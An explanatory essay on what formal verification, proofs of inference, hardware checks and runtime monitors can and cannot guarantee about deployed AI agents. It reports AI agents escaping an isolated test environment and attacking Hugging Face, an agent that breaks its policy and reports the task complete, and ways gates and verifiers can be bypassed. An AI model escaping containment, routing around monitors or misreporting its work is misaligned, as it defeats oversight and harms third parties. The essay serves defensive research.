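# Formal verification and AI safety after deployment: what proofs can guarantee and where they stop

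## What is proved, and when the proof is checked

Formal verification uses mathematical deduction to prove that a system meets a precisely stated condition in every case the condition covers. Chip designers use it routinely, and software engineers have applied it to an operating-system kernel and a compiler. It starts from a specification, a formal statement of what the system must or must not do, and if it succeeds, it ends with a proof that a computer can check. The program that finds or checks the proof is called the verifier. A result in a form that another party can check mechanically is called a certificate.

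*Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a research agenda discussed by more than 100 conference participants from 11 countries, says formal verification offers "a 100% guarantee given specified assumptions". That guarantee makes it attractive for AI safety, but the agenda adds that current methods cannot yet give strong assurance about how the most advanced AI systems behave. Existing proofs therefore cover something narrower than "this AI is safe", and their value in use depends on what they cover and when someone checks them.

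### Testing and proof

A test checks a system's result on one input. In *Structured programming*, a 1969 working document, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra observed that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that none remain. He argued that a program accepts far too many different inputs for any sample to settle the question, so a proof of correctness should depend only on the program's text. The number of possible inputs is even larger for neural networks. A colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels, for example, can take $256^{1{,}800{,}000}$ different values.

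A passed test settles only the case tested, a limit that Kang and Kim (2026) derive from computability theory in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*. They discuss an isolated environment that OpenAI had tested and validated, in which it ran AI agents on hacking exercises. In July 2026 the agents got out through the package registry, a service for fetching software, which had the environment's only internet connection, a restricted one. Some 700 agents then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kang and Kim note that the agents chained together vulnerabilities that no test had covered.

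A verifier is sound if it never accepts a false claim, and complete if, given enough time, it settles every claim in its class. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) allow a verifier to answer "true", "false" or "unknown", and count it as complete if it answers "true" whenever the property holds. Either soundness or completeness is easy to achieve without the other. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound, and a search for counterexamples that answers "true" whenever it finds none is complete in their sense, because a true claim has no counterexamples.

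Soundness matters more for safety, and the scoring of the field's annual contest reflects this. Under the rules in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a correct proof or a valid counterexample earns ten points, "unknown" earns zero, and a wrong answer loses 150.

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, showed that an unsound verifier can approve thousands of answers it should reject. They took an ordinary network that recognises handwritten digits and repeatedly halved the weights in one layer and doubled those in the next, which leaves the network's answers unchanged. They then ran an existing certifier on it, a program that is supposed to approve an answer only if no change to the input within a small size limit could alter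 it. The certifier reported that the network was both accurate and robust on 98.42% of 10,000 test images. Tobler and colleagues then constructed changes within the limit that altered the answer on 8,682 of the images it had approved.

### Safety properties and invariants

In formal verification, "safety" has a narrower meaning than it does in everyday use. *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) defines a safety property as a statement that something will not happen, and a liveness property as a statement that something must happen. For example, "The agent never sends a file outside the company network" is a safety property, and "Every request eventually gets a reply" is a liveness property.

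Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the definition exact. Treat a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states $\sigma$, write $\sigma_i$ for its first $i$ states, and treat a property $P$ as the set of runs that satisfy it. Then $P$ is a safety property if

$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\; \forall \beta:\; \sigma_i\beta \notin P .$$

In words, whenever a run breaks the property, there is a point in the run after which no continuation $\beta$ can repair it. A finite stretch of behaviour is therefore enough to refute a safety property. "Every request eventually gets a reply" is not a safety property, because after any finite stretch the reply might still come. A safety property can never require that anything get done, so an idle agent satisfies "never sends a file outside the network".

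A proof of a safety property must cover runs of any length, and a finite proof can do this because it does not follow individual runs. Lamport illustrates the method with two processes that share a buffer holding at most $b$ messages. The producer counts the messages it has put in ($s$), and the consumer counts those it has taken out ($r$). The producer waits until $s-r<b$, puts a message in, and then adds one to $s$. The consumer waits until $s-r>0$, takes a message out, and then adds one to $r$. (Lamport's counters wrap around, but unbounded ones make the argument easier to follow.) The two processes can interleave their steps in any order, forever. The safety property is that the producer never adds a message to a full buffer.

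The obvious thing to prove is that the number of messages in the buffer, $n$, never exceeds $b$. This is true, but nobody can prove it one step at a time as it stands. Imagine a full buffer and a producer that has already passed its waiting test. That state satisfies $n \le b$, and the very next step breaks it. The state never arises in practice, but the bare claim $n \le b$ does not contain the reason. So the proof needs a stronger statement, one that tracks how far each process has got:

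$$n = s - r + p - c ,$$

where $p$ is 1 while the producer has put in a message it has not yet counted, $c$ is 1 while the consumer has removed one it has not yet counted, and both are otherwise 0. The statement also includes that $s-r$ never exceeds $b$, and that it stays below $b$ from the moment the producer passes its test until it updates $s$.

At the start every quantity is zero, so the statement holds. Putting a message in raises $n$ and $p$ together, and counting it raises $s$ and lowers $p$, so the equation still holds. The consumer's steps preserve it in the same way. The consumer can only lower $s-r$, so it cannot invalidate a test the producer has already passed. When the producer is about to add a message, $p=0$ and $s-r<b$, so $n<b$ and there is room for the message.

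A statement of this sort is an invariant. *Simplifying Safety Proofs with Forward-Backward Reasoning and Prophecy* (2026) gives the general form. Let $\iota$ describe the initial states, $\tau$ the possible steps and $\beta$ (now a formula) the bad states. The invariant $\varphi$ must hold at the start ($\iota \Rightarrow \varphi$), remain true after every step ($\varphi \wedge \tau \Rightarrow \varphi'$, where $\varphi'$ is the same statement after the step) and exclude the bad states ($\varphi \Rightarrow \neg\beta$). Each condition concerns a single state or a single step, and induction on the number of steps extends the result to every run. Finding $\varphi$ is usually the hard part.

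### Four objects and three times

In AI, a proof can be about the trained model itself. In the competition that Ladner and colleagues run, a problem consists of a network, a condition on its inputs, a condition on its outputs and a time limit. A typical problem is to determine whether a classifier gives the same label to every image within distance $\varepsilon$ of a given image. A proof that it does is a robustness certificate. The verifier computes bounds on the outputs for the whole region of inputs at once. It typically needs no invariant over time, because such a classifier runs once from input to output.

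A proof can also be about one output. Tobler and colleagues replaced the faulty certifier with one that works in two stages. After training, it computes for each pair of classes $i$ and $j$ a bound $L_{i,j}$ on how fast the gap between their scores can change as the input changes. Then, each time the network answers, it checks that the score of the winning class $i$ exceeds that of every other class $j$ by more than $\varepsilon L_{i,j}$. If so, no change to the input of size $\varepsilon$ or less can change the answer. They wrote both stages in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and proved the code correct.

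Mathematics is another example of a proof about one output. Lean is a proof assistant, which is software in which people or programs write proofs. When a model writes a proof for Lean, a small core program called the kernel accepts or rejects it, regardless of how the model found it. OpenAI released more than 700 AI-generated mathematical manuscripts in October 2026, many of them with Lean versions.

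The software around a model is a more traditional target for verification. *Containment Verification* (2026) concerns an agent's dispatch loop, the code that receives a model's proposed actions and carries them out. The proof shows that the loop performs only actions that a stated policy permits, whatever the model proposes, and it assumes nothing about the model's intentions or competence. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) considers similar targets, including the isolation of sensitive processes, access controls, and limits on moving data out. It acknowledges that verification cannot remove every risk, but argues that securing the parts that can be defined still leaves an agent fewer ways to exploit the system.

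The last object is the record of a computation. Customers of a large model cannot see what runs behind the service, so *NanoZK* (2026) warns that the provider may quietly swap in a cheaper model or return an answer that the advertised model never computed. A proof of inference addresses both worries by showing cryptographically that a stated model, run on a stated input, produced a stated output. In the system Liang Song built and describes in *FlashProve-Next* (2026), the provider first publishes a commitment, a sort of sealed fingerprint of its model and settings. After a response is finished, a background program checks random samples of the computation and proves that the provider holds a record consistent with that commitment, within stated tolerances. The proof does not establish that the response is harmless, since a faithful run of the committed model that produces instructions for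 a crime also gets a valid proof.

*zkLLMPoT* (2026) applies similar cryptography to evaluation, certifying the result of a test that an auditor chose for a model the developer had committed to. The auditor checks the proof after the computation is over, but the model may not have reached any users yet. A proof can therefore be checked after the computation but before any harm. The time that matters is the moment of effect, when an output changes something outside the system, for example when a payment goes through, a program deletes a file, or a person acts on an answer.

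Someone can therefore check a proof before deployment, before a given output takes effect, or after it takes effect. *A Survey of Runtime Monitoring Instrumentation Techniques* (2017) makes a related distinction for ordinary software. An online monitor works alongside the running system and slows it down somewhat, while an offline monitor inspects a recorded trace afterwards and adds little overhead beyond the logging. According to *Towards Runtime Adaptation of Actor Systems* (2017), offline monitoring detects problems late, once the system has stopped or has already done a great deal.

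Monitoring a system while it runs does not guarantee prevention either. Prevention requires a gate, which is a check that an output or action must pass before it takes effect, or a runtime monitor that can block or replace actions in time. As Kang and Kim point out about the July escape, a monitor can block only what passes through it.

| What the proof is about | Checked before deployment | Checked before an output takes effect | Checked after the effect |
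|---|---|---|---|
| The trained model | A classifier's label holds for every image near a given one, as in the contest of Ladner and colleagues | – | – |
| One output | – | No small change to the input could have altered this answer, as in the certifier of Tobler and colleagues | – |
| The software around the model | An agent's dispatch loop performs only permitted actions, as in *Containment Verification* | – | – |
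| The record of a computation | A committed model achieved this result on an auditor's test, as in *zkLLMPoT* | – | This response came from the committed model, as in the system of Song |

The empty cells could be filled. A provider could hold each response back until its proof of inference was ready, so that the proof worked as a gate, but this would delay the response. One system can also combine cells. Engineers check the proof about a verified dispatch loop's code once, before deployment, and the loop then acts as a gate by checking every action before it takes effect.

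### What every guarantee rests on

Whatever the cell, a proof protects the deployed system only if certain other things are true. Kang and Kim list four conditions, none of which the proof itself establishes:

1. The verifier is sound. Otherwise what it accepts may not be a proof, and even Lean's kernel has needed repairs for errors of this kind.
2. The logic is consistent. An inconsistent logic proves every statement, including the false ones.
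3. The specification says what people mean by it. A program can satisfy a formula labelled "no escape" and still escape, if the formula is wrong.
4. The formal model matches the deployed system.

Kang and Kim place the July escape under the last of these. The tests were based on the assumption that the package registry was only a channel for fetching packages, but the registry OpenAI deployed could also be made to send requests of its own. A safety proof based on the same assumption would have been valid, but the agents would still have escaped.

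The mismatch can be much smaller than a forgotten channel. In double-precision arithmetic that rounds downwards, $2^{53}+1-2^{53}$ is 0, but $2^{53}-2^{53}+1$ is 1. Szász and colleagues exploited such differences to build networks that behave one way in exact arithmetic, which verifiers analyse, and another way in a particular deployment environment.

*AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (2026) likewise argues that even when a system checks proofs step by step as it runs, checking a step does not ensure that the specification is legitimate or that the step's assumptions about its environment are true.

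A guarantee's trusted base is everything it relies on that has not been proved. *Containment Verification* lists its trusted base, which is good practice and makes the four conditions concrete. The Dafny verifier has to be sound, and the policy has to forbid the right things. Nearly all the rest concerns whether the deployed system matches what was proved: the compiler that turns the proved code into running code, the parser that turns the model's text into actions, and the assumption that the agent can affect the outside world only through the loop. If someone later gives the agent a second route to the internet, that assumption fails, and the theorem is still true but no longer guarantees that the agent is contained.

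Even when all four conditions hold, a proof can come too late, because the bad event in a safety property by definition cannot be undone. Whether a proof can prevent a harm or only show that it occurred depends on what is proved and when the proof is checked.

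## Proofs made after a computation has run

A proof about the record of a computation cannot exist before the record does. A short argument leads from this to the conclusion that such proofs cannot prevent harm:

1. A check prevents an effect only if the check finishes before the effect occurs.
2. A proof about a run comes after the run, and the check of that proof comes later still.
3. So no check of such a proof can prevent an effect that occurs during the run.

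The first premise is nearly true by definition. The second is true of proofs of inference, because the statement being proved includes the output, which doesn't exist until the model has produced it. It is false of proofs about code, such as the one in *Containment Verification*, which engineers complete before any run. The argument therefore applies only to proofs about particular runs, and only to effects that occur before the run ends, which excludes a payment that goes through an hour later.

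Within those limits the argument is sound. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a review of 38 studies of agents built on language models, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) also conclude that checking after execution helps auditors but comes too late for harm the agent did while it was running. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, met the same limit with a system that runs a coding agent's commands in an isolated environment and reverses those that an automatic approver rejects. The system cannot reverse an effect that has left the environment, such as a password sent to another machine, so they switched off the environment's outgoing network access.

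### How a proof of inference works

The provider of a commercial model usually wants to keep its weights secret (the numbers that training has set), so it cannot let customers rerun the model to check a response. It can offer a zero-knowledge proof instead, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning*, write the statement as an equation. For a public input $x$ and a public output $\hat{y}$, the provider knows weights $\theta$ such that

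$$f_\theta(x) - \hat{y} = 0 ,$$

where $f$ is the network. On its own this would be nearly worthless, because a dishonest provider could pick weights to fit whatever output it liked. Something has to fix the weights in advance, so the procedure has four steps:

1. The provider commits to the weights. It publishes a short string computed from them, which gives nothing away about them and which it cannot later match to different weights.
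2. The provider and the customer translate the network into an arithmetic circuit, a long list of additions and multiplications on whole numbers modulo a large prime $p$. Matrix multiplications translate directly. Other operations need help. For a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, the provider supplies the sign of each number as an extra value, and the circuit includes a test that the sign is right.
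3. The provider runs the model and then builds a proof that the committed weights, put through the circuit, turn this input into this output.
4. The customer checks the proof against the input, the output and the commitment.

The check can be much shorter than the computation because of a technique called the sumcheck protocol. Much of the work in a network consists of long sums, since every entry of a matrix product is a sum of products. The protocol lets the provider convince the customer of the value of a sum without the customer adding up the terms. Take a tiny case, in which the provider claims that

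$$\sum_{b_1,b_2\in\{0,1\}} h(b_1,b_2) = 11, \qquad h(b_1,b_2) = 1 + 2b_1 + 3b_1b_2 .$$

The provider sums $h$ over $b_2$ only and sends the resulting formula, $q_1(z) = h(z,0)+h(z,1) = 2+7z$. The customer checks that $q_1(0)+q_1(1) = 2+9 = 11$ and picks a random number, say 5. The provider must then show that $q_1(5)=37$ is correct, so it sends $q_2(z) = h(5,z) = 11+15z$. The customer checks that $q_2(0)+q_2(1) = 11+26 = 37$, picks another random number, say 4, and computes $h(5,4)=71$ directly. This equals $q_2(4)$, so the customer accepts.

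A provider that claimed 12 would have to send a different straight line instead of $q_1$. Two different lines cross at most once, so the chance that a random point lands on the crossing is at most 1 in $p$ per round. The false line therefore almost certainly has the wrong value at that point, which leaves the provider with another false claim to defend in the next round. The customer detects the false claim when it computes $h$ directly. A sum over $m$ such variables has $2^m$ terms but takes only $m$ rounds to check.

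In a real network, $h$ describes one layer of the circuit, and its final value depends on the layer before. The claim about the output therefore becomes a claim about the previous layer, and so on back to the input and the weights, where it is checked against the commitment. *zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) explains how providers avoid exchanging messages with the customer to prove each response. The provider generates the "random" numbers itself by hashing everything it has sent so far, which stops it from choosing numbers that would let a false claim pass. This shortcut is part of the trusted base. Cryptographers have found practical attacks that make false statements pass verification when the circuit is deep enough to compute the hash function and the commitment itself. Sanjaya and colleagues assume that the systems they build on are free of this weakness.

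Existing systems also prove a slightly different computation from the one a graphics processor (GPU) would normally perform. They first convert the model to fixed-point numbers, which suit the circuit, whereas GPUs use floating-point numbers and round at every step. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang point out this difference in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. They consider it acceptable for inference but not for proofs about training, which are meant to show exactly which operations the hardware carried out.

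Even if all this holds, the customer knows only that this model gave this output on this input, not that the output is harmless. More ambitious proofs about agents have a similar limit. *Proof of Execution* (2026) describes a system that proves an agent's run stayed within a contract, a list of what the agent may do. If the contract allows something harmful, the agent can do it and the proof will still be valid.

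### What it costs, and an agent that acts within a second

Sanjaya and colleagues measured how long such proofs take for GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019. On a machine with 192 processor cores, the model generated a response of 64 tokens (words or fragments of words) in 94.55 milliseconds. An existing system called zkGPT then took 147.7 seconds to prove the computation, about 1,560 times as long. Extra cores hardly help zkGPT. It needed 160.5 seconds with 16 threads (parallel strands of work), and beyond that the threads mostly wait for data from memory.

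zkComposer divides the network into up to twelve pieces and proves them in parallel. To stop a dishonest provider from altering the numbers that pass from one piece to the next, it includes a single commitment to those numbers in the proofs of both neighbouring pieces, so both proofs must concern the same numbers. With twelve pieces, the proof took 30.6 seconds, which was 4.83 times faster than zkGPT but more than 300 times as long as generating the response. Checking the proof took 0.27 seconds, nearly three times as long as generating the response on this small model. At 256 tokens, proving took 88.5 seconds and checking took 2.9 seconds with the best arrangement.

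Proofs take longer for larger models. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that zkLLM, the fastest earlier system for language models, takes up to 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. An essay from IFP, a US policy institute, calls cryptographic methods of this sort "egregiously expensive" for AI. The essay recommends special hardware instead, which its author helped to design, but the measurements support its description of the cryptographic methods.

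Suppose that an agent runs on GPT-2 and that each action takes effect one second after the agent receives its input. (GPT-2 is far too weak to use this way, but the available figures are for that model.) The provider starts the proof as soon as the response is complete.

| Time since the input arrived | With zkGPT | With zkComposer |
|---|---|---|
| Response complete | 0.09 s | 0.09 s |
| Action takes effect | 1 s | 1 s |
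| Proof complete | 147.8 s | 30.7 s |
| Check complete | 148.1 s | 31.0 s |

If the agent keeps taking one action per second, it will have completed 148 actions by the time the first check finishes with zkGPT, and 30 with zkComposer. The provider would need about 31 of these 192-core machines to prove responses as fast as the agent produces them, and every check would still finish half a minute late. To finish a check before the action takes effect, proving and checking together would have to be about 34 times faster than with zkComposer, even for this model, which is tiny by current standards.

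### Holding the output back

The agent in this example does not wait for the check, but it could. Tegmark and Omohundro write in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that computations are dangerous to people only when they lead to harmful actions in the world. If the provider keeps each response inside the system until its proof has passed, a failed check prevents the response from affecting the world, even though the computation has already run.

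With zkComposer's timings, the agent could then act about once every 31 seconds, and a task of twenty short steps would take more than ten minutes instead of twenty seconds. That delay would make a chatbot unusable, but it would matter much less for a bank transfer that settles the next day or a laboratory order that a technician collects in the morning.

Such a gate blocks any response that did not come from the committed model, so it protects users if an intruder has swapped the weights or the provider has substituted a cheaper model. If the committed model proposes to delete a customer's database, the proof is still valid and the gate lets the command through. How much harm the gate prevents therefore depends on what people have established about the model beforehand. Sanjaya and colleagues give the example of a model verified to satisfy a formal property such as fairness. That verification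 does not help a customer whose response comes from another model. A proof of inference shows the customer that the response came from the verified model. To stop harmful actions by the committed model, the gate has to examine the actions themselves.

The amount of computation each proof covers also matters. A chatbot's run ends with a single response, but an agent calls tools during its run, for example to query a database, send a message or write a file. If the provider proves a twenty-step run as a whole, nineteen steps may already have had their effects by the time the proof begins. To prevent this, the provider has to hold back each tool call until the computation behind it is proved, which delays every call.

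Even a gate on every call cannot prevent or undo all of a run's effects. Rejecting the output does not recover the electricity and processor time the run has used. If the agent sends data out by a route that the gate does not cover, the data cannot be retrieved. Restoring a saved copy of the system repairs only local damage. *Parallax* (2026) describes an agent system that takes a snapshot before an action and can return to it if someone later finds the action harmful. The system can bring back a deleted file, but it cannot guarantee to reverse effects outside its own environment, such as an email that someone has read. *Parallax* recommends human approval before irreversible actions of that kind.

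### Deterrence, attribution and treaties

Proofs made after a computation has run can also deter harm, because a company or government that expects auditors to find a violation may decide against it. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, bases its whole scheme on deterrence. The scheme is meant for rival states that have agreed on limits to AI, such as running only approved models, but do not trust each other's hardware.

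In the scheme, simple devices on a data centre's network cables compute hashes (short fingerprints) of all the traffic. Only the hashes go to the other side, while the operator keeps the traffic. Later, the other side picks some hashes at random and demands the matching data. The data go into a sealed environment inside the data centre, where computers belonging to each side rerun the computation and compare their results. Only the verdict leaves this environment. The operator fails the audit if it cannot produce data that match a hash. Zero-knowledge proofs could replace the sealed environment, but Cankaya treats them as a fallback if they become practical.

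Cankaya takes the condition for deterrence from earlier work in cryptography. If $q$ is the probability of detection, $C$ the cost of being caught and $G$ the expected gain from cheating, then cheating does not pay when

$$q\,C > G .$$

Random sampling can make $q$ large even when auditors check only a small fraction of workloads, provided the cheater has to cheat many times. Suppose auditors examine one workload in a thousand and recognise every violation they see. The chance of catching at least one of $k$ forbidden workloads is then $1-0.999^k$, which is 99.3% for 5,000 forbidden workloads but 0.1% for a single one. Deterring a single violation would therefore take a penalty more than a thousand times the gain. So sampling works well against secret training runs and large covert operations, which involve many similar steps, but offers little protection against one disastrous output. It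 also fails to deter anyone who expects to gain so much that being caught no longer matters, or an agent that does harm by mistake.

Auditors find only what they look for. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) makes this point about coding agents, where a test passes if it does not cover the part of a file that the agent corrupted. Stored records help because auditors can recheck them later with better software. Cankaya notes that a cheater then has to evade today's software and also guess what future software will miss.

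Attribution is difficult because a proof or a hash can show that two records differ, but not why. The mismatch might come from cheating, a cosmic ray or a bug in the auditors' software. Deterrence weakens if operators can always blame a malfunction, but false alarms will wreck the agreement if the other side treats every malfunction as a violation. Cankaya proposes testing the system for typical false alarms and agreeing in advance on a sequence of increasingly thorough investigations, but leaves the details of that sequence open.

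In treaty verification, a check made after one computation often still comes well before the harm the treaty is meant to prevent. Training a large model takes millions of steps, and any damage usually occurs once people use the model. An auditor who finds a violation partway through training can still stop it or block the release, which fits Kang and Kim's advice to prove things before deployment.

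Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a system of this kind for training. The developer commits to its data, starting weights and network design, then publishes fingerprints of intermediate results at every step. The auditor's device records fingerprints of the traffic between machines, so that the developer cannot invent a consistent but false history. When the auditor challenges a step, the developer reruns it and proves that the results match the fingerprints. The proof covers randomly chosen parts of the calculation, in the GPU's own floating-point arithmetic. The same system could enforce an invariant throughout training, such as keeping total computation below the legal limit.

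The proposal estimates that the developer's costs would rise by about 2–10% for a model with 405 billion parameters. An earlier estimate put the overhead of zero-knowledge proofs of training at about 500,000 times. Most of the difference comes from proving only samples of the computation rather than all of it. Nobody has built the system, and the proposal lists thirteen open problems and puts a working prototype about three years away. It does not yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, and many of the most advanced models now depend on both.

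### Chips that check their own use

A check inside the chip could act while a computation is still running, so the after-the-fact argument would no longer apply. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose a design called FlexHEG, which seals each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, simpler chip, the guarantee processor. This processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world and can access everything that goes in or out. If someone tries to open the enclosure, the processor wipes its secret keys and can also destroy the AI chip by blowing tiny fuses.

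The owner of a FlexHEG device can use it to prove claims about the computation it has run. Each guarantee processor issues signed receipts for the work its chip has done. Other processors can combine receipts for amounts $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ of computation into one for $X+Y+Z$, then certify that a model took less than some limit $L$ without revealing the exact total or the method. An owner can also prove that a data centre had no capacity left for a secret training run, by showing that receipts for permitted work add up to its full capacity. Because these proofs come after the computation, they prevent harm only through deterrence or a later check.

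The device can also enforce rules. Petrie and colleagues suggest that it could test a model's abilities at intervals during training and stop the training once the model passes a set threshold. It could also encrypt a finished model so that it runs only on approved devices and with its safeguards in place. The owner, a government or a group of states could have the power to change the rules. These measures can prevent harm directly, because the chip does not do the forbidden work or does not release the result.

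No such device exists yet. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Ansari rates twenty mechanisms by how close they are to use, and places on-chip metering, including FlexHEG, among those that still need basic research and development. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, followed by another four years before enough chips carry the technology. Nobody has published figures for how much the guarantee processor would slow the chip down by handling all its traffic. Nvidia's H100 chips already count their own operations, which would be an easier starting point, but Nvidia designed the counters for debugging, and software can access them too easily for them to be secure against someone determined to cheat. In *Beyond Training* (2026), Ansari reviews another twenty mechanisms for models already in use. Fifteen have some commercial basis today, but none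 is adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself.

Better engineering would not remove every limit. Petrie and colleagues concede that misuse often depends on what someone later does with a result, which the device has no information about. FlexHEG can separate good uses from bad ones only where the computations differ, and a search for weaknesses in a computer system involves the same calculations whether the user means to repair them or exploit them.

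This concession changed the proposal. David Dalrymple, one of the four, originally suggested that each chip enforce an internationally agreed set of rules by itself and report nothing to anyone. The four now think this is unlikely to work, at least at first. A chip cannot measure malicious intent, and nobody can yet define many of the safety properties of advanced AI precisely enough for an automatic check to withstand deliberate evasion. Owners would therefore have to share some information with the authorities, and early versions would probably need physical inspections too. Petrie and colleagues also want to combine the chips with ordinary intelligence work and rewards for whistleblowers, which can supply some of the missing context about people's intentions.

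## Checking an agent's action before it takes effect

A gate that checks each action before it runs can stop some harmful actions by the committed model, which a proof of inference cannot do. The model only writes text, and software carries out the tool calls in that text, such as a request to refund an order to a particular card. The gate sits between the two, compares each call with a formal policy, and blocks any that fail.

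*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes what happens when no gate checks an agent's actions. The developer puts the policy in a document and instructs the model to follow it, but the tools accept any well-formed call. If the model breaks the policy by cancelling a non-refundable booking, the cancellation goes through without an error, and the agent may report the task as complete.

Such a gate can also be fast, because it doesn't need a new proof for each action. Each check is an ordinary computation, often just a few comparisons.

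### A payment agent with a daily limit

Suppose an agent pays a small company's bills, and the company wants it to spend at most 100 dollars a day. The gate keeps a running total $s$, which it resets to 0 at midnight. When the agent proposes a payment of $a$ dollars, the gate checks that $a$ is positive and that

$$s + a \le 100 .$$

If both conditions hold, the gate adds $a$ to $s$ and sends the payment. Otherwise it sends nothing and leaves $s$ unchanged. If the agent proposes payments of 60, 50, 40 and 1 dollars in one day, the gate sends the 60, refuses the 50 because the total would reach 110, sends the 40 and refuses the 1.

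A short induction proves that the day's payments never total more than 100 dollars, however many payments the agent proposes. Let $s_k$ be the running total after $k$ proposals. The day starts with $s_0 = 0$, which is within the limit. Suppose that $s_k \le 100$ and the agent proposes another payment, $a$. If the gate sends it, then $s_{k+1} = s_k + a$, which the gate has just checked is at most 100. If the gate refuses, then $s_{k+1} = s_k$, which is at most 100 by assumption.

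The proof does not depend on how the agent chose $a$, so the limit holds whether the model is careful, confused or controlled by an attacker. The company can also replace the model without redoing the proof.

Suppose a fraudster emails the company a fake invoice for 90 dollars, and the agent treats it as genuine. If the agent has spent nothing that day, then $0 + 90 \le 100$ and the gate sends the money. The theorem still holds, because it covers only the amount, not the recipient or whether the company owes anything. But the daily limit caps the loss even if nobody recognises the fraud. If every payment for 30 days went to fraudsters, the company would lose at most 3,000 dollars.

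The company could add a rule that the recipient must be on an approved list, and a similar induction would prove that the gate enforces it. The rule would stop this payment, but the company's protection would then depend on who is on the list.

A gate that refused every payment would also satisfy the theorem. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* deals with this by putting two bounds on what a system can do:

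$$L_{\min} \subseteq L_{\text{system}} \subseteq L_{\max} .$$

Here $L_{\max}$ contains the behaviour that the specification permits, and $L_{\min}$ contains the behaviour that must remain possible. For the payment agent, $L_{\min}$ might include paying a 20-dollar invoice from an approved supplier on a day when the agent has spent nothing. The induction proves only the right-hand inclusion. The left-hand inclusion needs its own proof, which would show that the agent can pay the invoice but not that it will pay it.

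### What a monitor can enforce

The daily limit is a safety property because a finite stretch of behaviour is enough to show that the total has passed 100 dollars. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider considered monitors that watch a run step by step and halt it when the next step would break the policy. He proved that they can enforce only safety properties.

The proof uses three limits on a monitor. The monitor observes only the current run, so whether a run satisfies the policy must depend on that run alone. It also can't observe future steps, so it can't allow an unacceptable beginning even if later steps might correct it, because the run might stop there. The policy must therefore reject every continuation of a beginning that it rejects. Finally, the monitor can reject a run only after finitely many steps. So every rejected run has a finite beginning that no continuation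 can make acceptable, which is Alpern and Schneider's definition of a safety property.

Schneider represents such a monitor as a state machine. To forbid a program from sending messages after it has read a file, the machine needs two states, "no file read yet" and "file read". The second state has no move for "send", so the monitor halts any program that tries to send a message after reading a file. The payment gate is the same kind of machine, with the running total as its state. When it refuses a payment, it lets the agent carry on instead of halting it. Schneider notes that giving monitors this option does not enlarge the set of policies they can enforce. Several monitors can run together and enforce all their policies, so the company can add rules to its gate one at a time.

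The theorem excludes some policies that people care about. Whether a program's output reveals a secret depends on what the output would have been if the secret had been different, and a monitor observes only the actual run. A monitor also cannot guarantee that a customer who has paid will be served. It can block anything else the seller tries to do after taking the money, but it cannot make the seller act.

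Monitors also can't enforce some safety properties. For example, "Nobody waits more than ten seconds for the printer" is a safety property, but halting a program can't enforce it because the clock keeps running. Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006), add that a monitor must be able to compute its verdict at each step. They found that some policies meet this condition and yet no real monitor can enforce them, so Schneider's class is only an upper bound on what monitors can enforce.

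A monitor can enforce more policies if it can suppress a program's actions and insert actions of its own. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker studied such monitors in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005). The monitor's output must always obey the policy, and the monitor must not change a run that already obeys it.

A transfer between two accounts consists of a debit and then a credit. A debit alone breaks the rules, but the requirement that a credit follow it is not a safety property, because the later credit repairs the violation. A monitor that can only halt the program must either stop it at the debit, which blocks every transfer, or let the debit through and risk the program stopping before the credit. An editing monitor holds the debit back while the program continues as if it had happened, then releases both entries when the credit arrives.

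Ligatti and colleagues proved that this method works for renewal properties. A policy is a renewal property if an endless run obeys it exactly when infinitely many of the run's finite beginnings do. The monitor must also be able to decide whether each finite beginning obeys the policy, and the policy must allow the program to do nothing. Renewal properties include every safety property and some liveness properties, such as "a program that does anything must eventually record an audit entry". The monitor enforces this policy by releasing nothing until the program records the entry.

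Holding actions back works only if the program can continue without their real effects. For example, a monitor that only pretends to send an email can't wait for the reply before deciding whether to send the email for real. This seriously restricts the method for agents, since much of their work is contacting other systems and acting on the answers.

Rewriting a program before it runs can enforce policies that no monitor can. Hamlen and colleagues give the example of a secret file whose existence must not affect what a program does. To enforce this, a monitor would have to compare the program's behaviour with and without the file, and no algorithm can do that for every program. A rewriter avoids the comparison by changing the program so that every directory listing omits the file. This stops the program from reacting to the file, and doesn't change its behaviour if it already ignored the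 file. Rewriting can't enforce every policy, such as the requirement that a program halt on at least one input. No rewriter can make every program meet that requirement without changing the halting behaviour of some programs that already meet it.

Monitors also have an advantage over analysis done before a program runs. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will ever write to the part of the disk from which the computer starts. A monitor does not need to predict this, because it can intervene when the program is about to write there. Some programs need no monitor because they come with a proof that they never break the policy.

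### Every route must pass through the gate

All these results assume that the monitor sees every relevant action and that the program cannot alter the monitor. Let $E$ be the set of effects the agent can cause and $G$ the set of effects that pass through the gate. A proof about the gate establishes that every effect in $G$ obeys the policy. For every effect in $E$ to obey it, the system must also satisfy

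$$E \subseteq G ,$$

which is a fact about how people have built and configured the system. If the company also gives the payment agent a credit card, the running total no longer counts everything the agent spends.

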